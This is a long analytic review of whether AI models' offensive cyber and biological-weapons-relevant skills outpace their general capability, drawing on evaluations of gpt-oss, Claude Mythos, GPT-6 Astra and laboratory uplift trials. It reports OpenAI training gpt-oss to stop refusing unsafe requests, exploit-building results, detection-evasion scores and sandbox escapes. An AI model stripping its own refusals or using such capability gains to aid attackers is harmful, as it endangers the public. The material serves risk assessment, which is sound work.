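The gains also differed widely between benchmarks. Reasoning models did no better than their predecessors on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, but gained more than five percentage points on most of the others. They improved a great deal at competition mathematics but hardly at all at creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that this is largely because some answers are easier to check than others, though there are exceptions. For example, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of generating original answers to open-ended questions, even though GPT-4.5 was known for its writing and probably took more compute to train.

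This is mixed evidence for the targeted view. The gains were largest where developers could check answers, as the view predicts. But some improvement on nine out of ten benchmarks is a general gain, which would show up in the general index. Benchmarks tend to use questions with definite answers, so the gains may spread less to real work. Even so, training a model intensively on hacking might also improve its coding and planning.

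### OpenAI's attempt to train a dangerous specialist

OpenAI ran the most direct test on hazards before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. It tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss, which has 120 billion parameters, with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

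The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because the model had been furthest behind human experts at this task in early experiments.

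To raise the model's cyber skill, the researchers trained it on 264 hacking exercises from security competitions, giving it a terminal and a browser. They then tested it on professional-level exercises it had not seen and on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must combine several steps. OpenAI rated four ranges easy and one medium.

The main baseline was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with human experts and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. None of the three received the same malicious training, so the comparison understates how dangerous they could become.

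| Test | Result for gpt-oss after targeted training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge, below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organization | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking exercises | Slightly better than before training, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
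| Cyber ranges without hints | 0%, as for every other model tested |

Biology scores rose substantially during training. On written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so only a small part was new biological skill. An attacker would benefit either way, but the result is weak evidence of how far practice can raise biological skill.

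Neither of those improvements was available in cyber. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and the trained model ignored the browser 74% of the time. The browser helped with the task only 4% of the time. Training on successful demonstrations from a stronger model and choosing among several candidate actions each added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

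Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. Hacking exercises did not fix these failures of general competence at long tasks. For this model, at least, general ability seems to have limited the hazard, as the opposing view would predict.

The result is weaker evidence about what targeted training can achieve in general. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have helped. The model had also already had extensive reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, which had probably captured the easiest gains. And OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it stood to benefit from a reassuring result.

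A more capable base model might also benefit more from the same training. Gundlach and colleagues showed that gains can depend on scale, and Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from the methods they surveyed. Another reason to expect this is that a better model succeeds on more of the hard tasks and so has more to learn from. Each new open model would therefore need its own test, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such worst-case testing as a necessary step before release.

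### Later evidence from stronger models

Xiaomi started with a model much more capable than gpt-oss and trained it on far more tasks. Cyber tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning and trained a single skill, producing an input that triggers a known bug. The table compares the previous version, the new models and Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
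|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 16.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | no score |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an exploit) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 |

Here cyber skill rose greatly, which OpenAI had failed to achieve with gpt-oss. But software engineering and office work improved just as much, so cyber skill did not rise alone. Much of the improvement also came before the reinforcement learning. On DeepSWE, the Pro model already scored 58.4 when that stage began, compared with 19.0 for its predecessor. Some of the cyber gain probably came from the earlier stages too, though the share is unknown.

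Flash, the smaller of the two new models, has less than a third as many parameters as Pro but does just as well on CyberGym at triggering bugs, a skill both models practised. Building exploits requires more than triggering a bug, and Flash scores a third as much as Pro on ExploitGym and about half as much on ExploitBench. Practice may have made up for Flash's smaller size on the trained skill without carrying over fully to the more dangerous one. However, both models' scores are near CyberGym's maximum, which could mask a difference between them, and Xiaomi spent almost three times as much on reinforcement learning for Pro.

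Opus 5 had no targeted cyber training, yet it beats both Xiaomi models on the two exploit tests. A strong general model can evidently be more dangerous than a weaker one with some relevant training. But Xiaomi did not train its models directly on building exploits, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done with that training.

A comparison of two Anthropic models is more favourable to the targeted view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations of general ability, and ahead on some. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, according to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. Models with similar general ability and almost equal skill at finding vulnerabilities can therefore differ threefold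 in the more dangerous skill of exploiting them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of direct training on attacks, because the models may also differ in size.

If developers can raise one hazard separately, they may also be able to lower it separately. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic described the resulting cyber skill as less advanced than that of Mythos Preview. To show that the reduction worked, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version that had the same general ability but was trained without these methods.

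## Offensive cyber skill: did it outrun the general trend in 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking skill. It gave access to selected companies and open-source maintainers through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. The model is probably the best test so far of whether a dangerous capability can advance faster than general capability, because several groups measured its cyber skill and Anthropic tracked its general capability with its own index. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend at turning software weaknesses into working attacks, but its general capability was ahead of trend by nearly as much, so the evidence that its cyber skill outran its general capability is fairly weak.

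### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

The biggest gains were in exploit development. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test on weaknesses that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That number exaggerates the range of Mythos Preview's skill, because almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs and that Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

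Academic benchmarks gave a similar result. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, covers 41 past weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of them. The only other system to gain full control on any used a proprietary scaffold and succeeded on two. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 past weaknesses, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran these Claude models itself, though the ExploitBench researchers checked the results and transcripts for their benchmark.

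The earlier stages of an attack improved much less. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows. A patch reveals roughly where the weakness was, which leaves the model to trigger the bug and then build an exploit for it. The table also includes the open-source test by Carlini and colleagues, in which each model had to find the bugs itself, with one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points.

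| Test | Models compared | Bugs triggered or found | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Firefox patches | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | 14 and 11 | 8 and 2 |
| 21 Windows patches | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | 18 and 15 | 8 and 0 |
| Open-source software | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 595 and about 260 minor crashes | 10 and 0 |

Opus 4.8 had weaker cyber results than Mythos Preview, even though it came out seven weeks later. These results don't show that cyber skill ran ahead of general capability, because Mythos Preview was also the stronger model overall. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the overall frontier beyond it.

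The larger gap in full exploits doesn't need a special explanation either, because a moderate gain at each step can turn almost no exploits into many, as in the ten-step attack described earlier.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding new weaknesses. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations and found the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organizations may have found more because they searched much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending.

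Some evidence suggests that they would have. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a vulnerability is easier than finding it unaided. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview then found one more low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

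Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in discovery was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses are serious. The open-source test suggests a somewhat larger gain, since Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of attempts. However, the two models' attempts may not have cost the same, and most minor crashes are far from a usable attack.

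### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI, a domain index for hacking, to show how unusual a model is for its date, which counts of exploits can't do. The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI added 15 suites of them, or 34 benchmarks if each difficulty level and simulated network is counted separately. Epoch AI first fits the general and cyber benchmarks together to estimate their difficulties and slopes. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

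On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were very likely ahead of the trend. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

Months of general progress are a better measure of the gap in cyber skill than ratios of exploit counts. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded more than ten times as often as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI assumes that only about 65% of the benchmark's weaknesses are exploitable, which gives adjusted success rates of 27% and 2.6%. If ExploitGym had a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the index formula would convert this tenfold difference into about 13 points. That is a big gap for two models released two months apart, but it is less than a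 year's progress at the general index's recent pace.

Some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because some people were discussing an early checkpoint, saved before development had finished, while others were discussing the stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. Epoch AI found the early checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. The seven-month lead applies to the April version.

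The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both versions on simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version completed it in 6 of 10, and was the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither network had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results apply to weakly defended systems.

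The two versions are the same model before and after further training, so comparing them could have been a good test of route independence. If the general index had barely moved between them, the extra training would have raised cyber skill and little else. But Epoch AI has no general ECI for the early version, only a Cyber ECI.

The Cyber ECI has other limits. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal simulated funds from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Anthropic helped create SCONE-bench and supplied Mythos Preview's results on all of these except AISI's networks. The index also mixes tests that allow one attempt with tests that allow up to 16. Most of the tests concern exploits and only one focuses on defence, so the index is not much help with the dispute over discovery.

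Epoch AI scales the Cyber ECI, like every domain index, to rise at the same pace as the general index, so it can't show whether cyber skill is growing faster over the long run. Even if cyber skill had risen twice as fast as general capability between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the Cyber ECI would still have risen by 20 points, the same as the general index. A one-off jump by a later model would still be visible because that model would stand out from neighbouring models, but detecting a lasting difference in pace requires a measure with its own units.

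### Cyber time horizons

AISI estimates the time horizon of models on a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months.

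METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. With a doubling time of T months, the horizon grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/T)

or about 5.9 for cyber and 7.2 for software. AISI also recalculated the cyber figure leaving out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The difference between cyber and software is therefore too small to mean much. If anything, software was slightly faster.

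This comparison is evidence against the idea that cyber skill had been improving faster than the general trend for years. It is inconclusive because software engineering is closely related to hacking, and both could have improved faster than skills such as biology or writing.

Cheng and colleagues report a much faster rise on another measure, the total dollar value that Claude models could steal on SCONE-bench. It doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. But the latest version covers only 12 smart contracts, some worth far more than others, so a model can raise its total sharply by exploiting one more. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. Dollars are therefore a poor unit for skill, and these doubling times are not comparable with AISI's.

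Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both greatly exceeded AISI's earlier trends for cyber horizons, but AISI can't measure by how much. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. A model that almost never fails on these tasks could have a horizon slightly beyond the longest one or far beyond it.

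AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores comparable over time. Without this limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. But the limit also means the estimates understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do, probably more so for recent models, which benefit more from extra tokens. The human timings are uncertain too, because experts completed just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

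Including Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This small change is weak evidence that the model's software skill rose less than its cyber skill, because one added model seldom changes the slope of a long trend much.

### Whether general capability jumped too

A seven-month lead in cyber skill means that cyber skill outran general capability only if the model's lead in general capability was shorter. Anthropic tracks general capability with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

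To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its best models against their dates, chooses a breakpoint and fits one line on each side of it:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

A ratio of 1 would mean a steady pace. Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. All of these choices show general capability accelerating, but the amount is very uncertain. The highest ratio comes from placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, so the later slope depends on two models and the interval between them. For instance, a gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24.

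A later calculation depends less on the exact date. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above it. In units of time, its general lead was

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years ≈ 5 months

This is within the interval of 3 to 13 months for its cyber lead. The difference between the two estimates puts cyber skill about 2 months ahead of general capability. Even if the general lead were known exactly, the interval for that difference would run from 2 months behind to 8 months ahead. The evidence is therefore compatible with either no special cyber jump or quite a large one.

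The two leads are only roughly comparable, even when both are converted to months, because the trends come from different groups of models. Anthropic's trend is based on its own models, while the Cyber ECI covers several developers. If Anthropic was already ahead of other developers in cyber skill before April, some of the seven-month lead already existed and wasn't part of a jump. Anthropic also warns that the AECI isn't directly comparable with the public index, because few models and tests connect its internal results with outside ones.

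The choice of benchmarks could also bias the comparison. If Anthropic's internal tests include many coding or security tasks, the AECI already includes some of the cyber gain, and subtracting it understates any cyber gain beyond the general trend. Anthropic describes the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty. Anthropic also had few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's general score has wide error bars.

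Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the same line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Mowshowitz infers that Mythos Preview led because it was larger. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by human researchers and has not published the details. Either cause would have increased Mythos Preview's effective compute, and its cyber skill would then have risen too, much as the view that hazards follow general capability predicts. But without a figure for training compute, the rise in effective compute is an inference from benchmark scores.

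### The disputed cause

Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump in Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, and that the same improvements made it better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Millidge, who argues that better data drive most algorithmic progress, suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model trained seriously on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning. Anthropic already had extensive software for training coding agents and experience building hacking tests for its safety evaluations. Millidge adds that the model's gains were largest in cyber, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. He has no inside information and considers this view tentative.

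The pattern of gains doesn't strongly favour either explanation, because full exploits would rise steeply under general improvement too. The general lead of about five months is harder to explain by Millidge's account alone, since hacking practice would have had to raise scores on many other benchmarks. But he also thinks Mythos Preview was a much larger model than its predecessors, which could account for the general lead. Direct practice would then only need to explain whatever cyber lead remains.

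The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on ordinary coding tasks in which the model finds and repairs bugs. Such tasks would teach much of what an attacker needs, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

GPT-5.5's results make an explanation specific to Anthropic less likely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took the results as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Two developers moved ahead of the cyber trend within a short time. Both might have started training on hacking, but their models might equally have improved at long coding tasks, which was already a goal for both developers.

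A later model's score suggests that general gains could have been enough to produce Mythos Preview's cyber skill. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic avoided training directly on offensive cyber tasks, scored 22.1% on ExploitGym in a comparison Xiaomi published. Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17.5%. Opus 5 therefore seems to have overtaken Mythos Preview on this benchmark within months. Mythos Preview had two hours for each task, so Opus 5's lead would be less impressive if it had longer.

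Some evidence also suggests that targeted work can raise cyber scores quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports a claim by the security company Armadin that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. But the company already considered those benchmarks saturated and useless by late 2025, so the result may be weak evidence of skill at exploiting real software.

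Millidge also predicted that other developers could match Mythos Preview's cyber skill within about a year, because the main obstacle was building the practice tasks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro, which practised triggering known bugs, reached 17.8% on ExploitGym within that time, so the prediction looks right so far on one benchmark. However, Xiaomi's model had also improved enormously at software engineering, so it's unclear which kind of training raised its score. Anthropic could settle the question for Mythos Preview by publishing the share of training spent on security tasks, or by comparing the model with a version trained without them.

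### From Mythos 5 to late 2026

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not repeat the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview had made. Anthropic found it far ahead of Opus 4.8 at exploit development but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. That is respectable progress for the two months between the Mythos models, but a faster trend should have produced another large jump. Mythos Preview therefore looks more like a step up to a higher level than the start of a permanently steeper trend.

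Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. Opus 5 had been close to Mythos 5 in general ability, so the exploit gap between similarly capable models described earlier probably remains.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A lower rate of harmful answers from Fable would therefore be due to the safeguards, not to weaker underlying capability. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model got better at finding vulnerabilities, the skill for which Mythos Preview's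 advantage had been hardest to establish.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described significant gains in agentic coding and cybersecurity in an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. By the time it released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had decided that it met the threshold, making it the company's first model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a suitably equipped GPT-6 Astra can discover unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems and invent new attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance.

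The simultaneous rise in coding and cyber skill is what a shared trend would produce, though OpenAI's statement is too general to show whether one rose faster. Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, are more specific. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
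| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its ability to evade detection hardly changed even though its other cyber skills improved, so cyber skills evidently do not all improve together. A real attacker facing active defenders would need to evade detection. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably at least as good at hacking, but tests on which GPT-6 Astra already scored 100% could not measure any further improvement.

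## Scientific and biological skill: knowledge, reasoning and laboratory work

Someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon might want a model to recall facts, reason about a problem with no published answer, or explain why an experiment keeps failing. These abilities haven't improved at the same pace. Recall of facts has broadly improved with general capability. Reasoning has improved much faster in mathematics than in biology, and models have helped novices in real laboratories less than their test scores would suggest. Biology also provides some of the best evidence that a developer can keep one dangerous capability low without reducing a model's general ability.

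### Knowledge

AISI tests models on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts, mostly with doctorates, average 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2022 scored about 40% below the experts in biology, and the best models of 2025 scored about 60% above them, which means scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. Models first beat the biology experts at the start of 2024 and the chemistry experts later.

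This is good evidence for a shared trend, but general capability changed too much over those three years to support a stronger claim. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) allows a closer comparison. Its questions cover practical problems in virology and were meant to have answers that nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI.

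Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50% on this test and Mythos Preview scored 57%, which fits Mythos Preview's higher general capability. Other scores match general capability less closely. Mythos 5 is a stronger general model than Mythos Preview but scored 56%, and Opus 4.8 scored 47%, slightly below its predecessor.

Such small differences probably mean little, because when two models score closely, a difference in writing style can look like a difference in dangerous capability. On another Anthropic test, a long written task about acquiring a virus, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned credit under the marking scheme.

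Many knowledge tests are also too easy to distinguish between current models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organization, found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many questions no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk, so an average over all the questions would understate those gains.

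SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated by the same method as the ECI. If both indices were on a common scale, they would give a domain residual for biology. That residual would still mix knowledge with reasoning, and a model may have one without the other.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) measures knowledge and reasoning separately in three AI models across eight scientific settings. It fits one statistical model to the knowledge tests and another to the reasoning tests, both using a formula much like the one behind the ECI. The two abilities were broadly correlated, as one would expect from a general index. The exception was retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients and reactions that could produce it. It required far more reasoning than one would predict from knowledge of chemistry alone.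 Three models are too few to establish how closely knowledge and reasoning are correlated in general.

### Reasoning, and the rise in mathematics

Mathematics shows how quickly reasoning can improve. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, a score that OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%.

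OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to explain the gains up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI.

The ECI formula gives a rough idea of how unusual the rise was. Going from 5% to 97.6% raises the log-odds of success by about 6.65. If Tier 4 had a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the corresponding gain in capability would be

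6.65 / 0.21 ≈ 32 points

At 15 points a year, the general index would have risen by only 17.5 points in those 14 months. Mathematics therefore seems to have moved well ahead of general capability, unless Tier 4 has an unusually steep slope of about 0.38. The gap could also be smaller than it looks, because general capability may have risen faster than 15 points a year in 2026, as Anthropic's index suggests, and because small differences in scores near 100% change the calculated gain a lot. A final score of 90%, for example, would have given a gain of about 24 points.

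Progress on the VCT was much slower. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. METR (2026) notes that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A year later, Mythos Preview scored 57%. With a slope of 0.21, this rise corresponds to a gain of only about 2.5 points, and even with WeirdML's shallow slope of 0.08, the gain is about 6.5. The models come from different developers, and some VCT questions may have disputed answers that keep even an excellent model well below 100%. Even so, it seems very unlikely that virology kept pace with mathematics.

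Scores rose faster on AISI's biology questions about failed experiments. Human experts score 44% on these questions, and no model beat them until mid-2024. The most advanced models now score almost 90% higher than the experts, or about 83%. Mathematics and biology each contain tasks of very different difficulty, so no single pair of benchmarks can measure the gap between the two fields.

One plausible reason for the gap is that reasoning training depends on checkable answers. A program can check a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second, while a proposed biology experiment may take days to run and can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it.

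Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show a similar pattern within biology. In one test, Dyno Therapeutics supplied RNA sequences, each with a measured score. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same exercise to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5 did better than 90% of them at prediction, and in one of its attempts it designed a better sequence than any of them had. Dyno had not published the data, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

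Mythos 5 did much worse at open-ended work, where no score was available. Expert reviewers found that it reliably combined and extended published ideas but rarely produced a new one. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it underestimated how errors would build up over a long project. These weaknesses fit the explanation based on checkable answers, but they don't prove it, because Anthropic has not published how much training the model had on each kind of task. Models could also be getting better at producing good scientific ideas faster than it looks, because researchers have no quick test for that skill.

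### Helping a novice on paper

The link between test scores and danger is most in doubt for laboratory work, because a person has to physically carry out the model's advice. Researchers measure how much a model helps by running uplift trials, in which they give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

Models clearly help with the parts that people can do on a computer. In a trial by AISI, non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because odds are not probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to 54% with a model. AISI judged feasibility with a ten-point marking scheme, and validated the scheme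 by checking selected protocols in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of computer-based work in eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people who could program did the coding and agentic tasks. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. However, this ratio depends heavily on how badly the internet-only group did, so it is not comparable with AISI's figure.

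### Helping a novice in the laboratory

An early laboratory trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), recruited only ten people, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to put a gene into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished all the steps, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance, and experts helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues treated the study as a pilot and recommended that later ones concentrate on how models help.

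*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without language models. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks represented the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, although the participants worked with a harmless one.

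Participants had no protocol and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant chemicals. The group with language models could use the internet and the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

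| Outcome | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, so the trial had little power to detect a difference in completion rates. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a slight disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but a fourfold increase like the one for computer-based work is unlikely.

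Models seemed to help people get further. A larger share of the group with models succeeded at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and this group finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and participants with models came to think less of the models as the trial went on.

Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, but AISI found in its own laboratory studies that people who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard tasks. AISI's finding doesn't show that the extra use helped, because more persistent people may both ask more questions and do better.

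### Bad advice or clumsy hands

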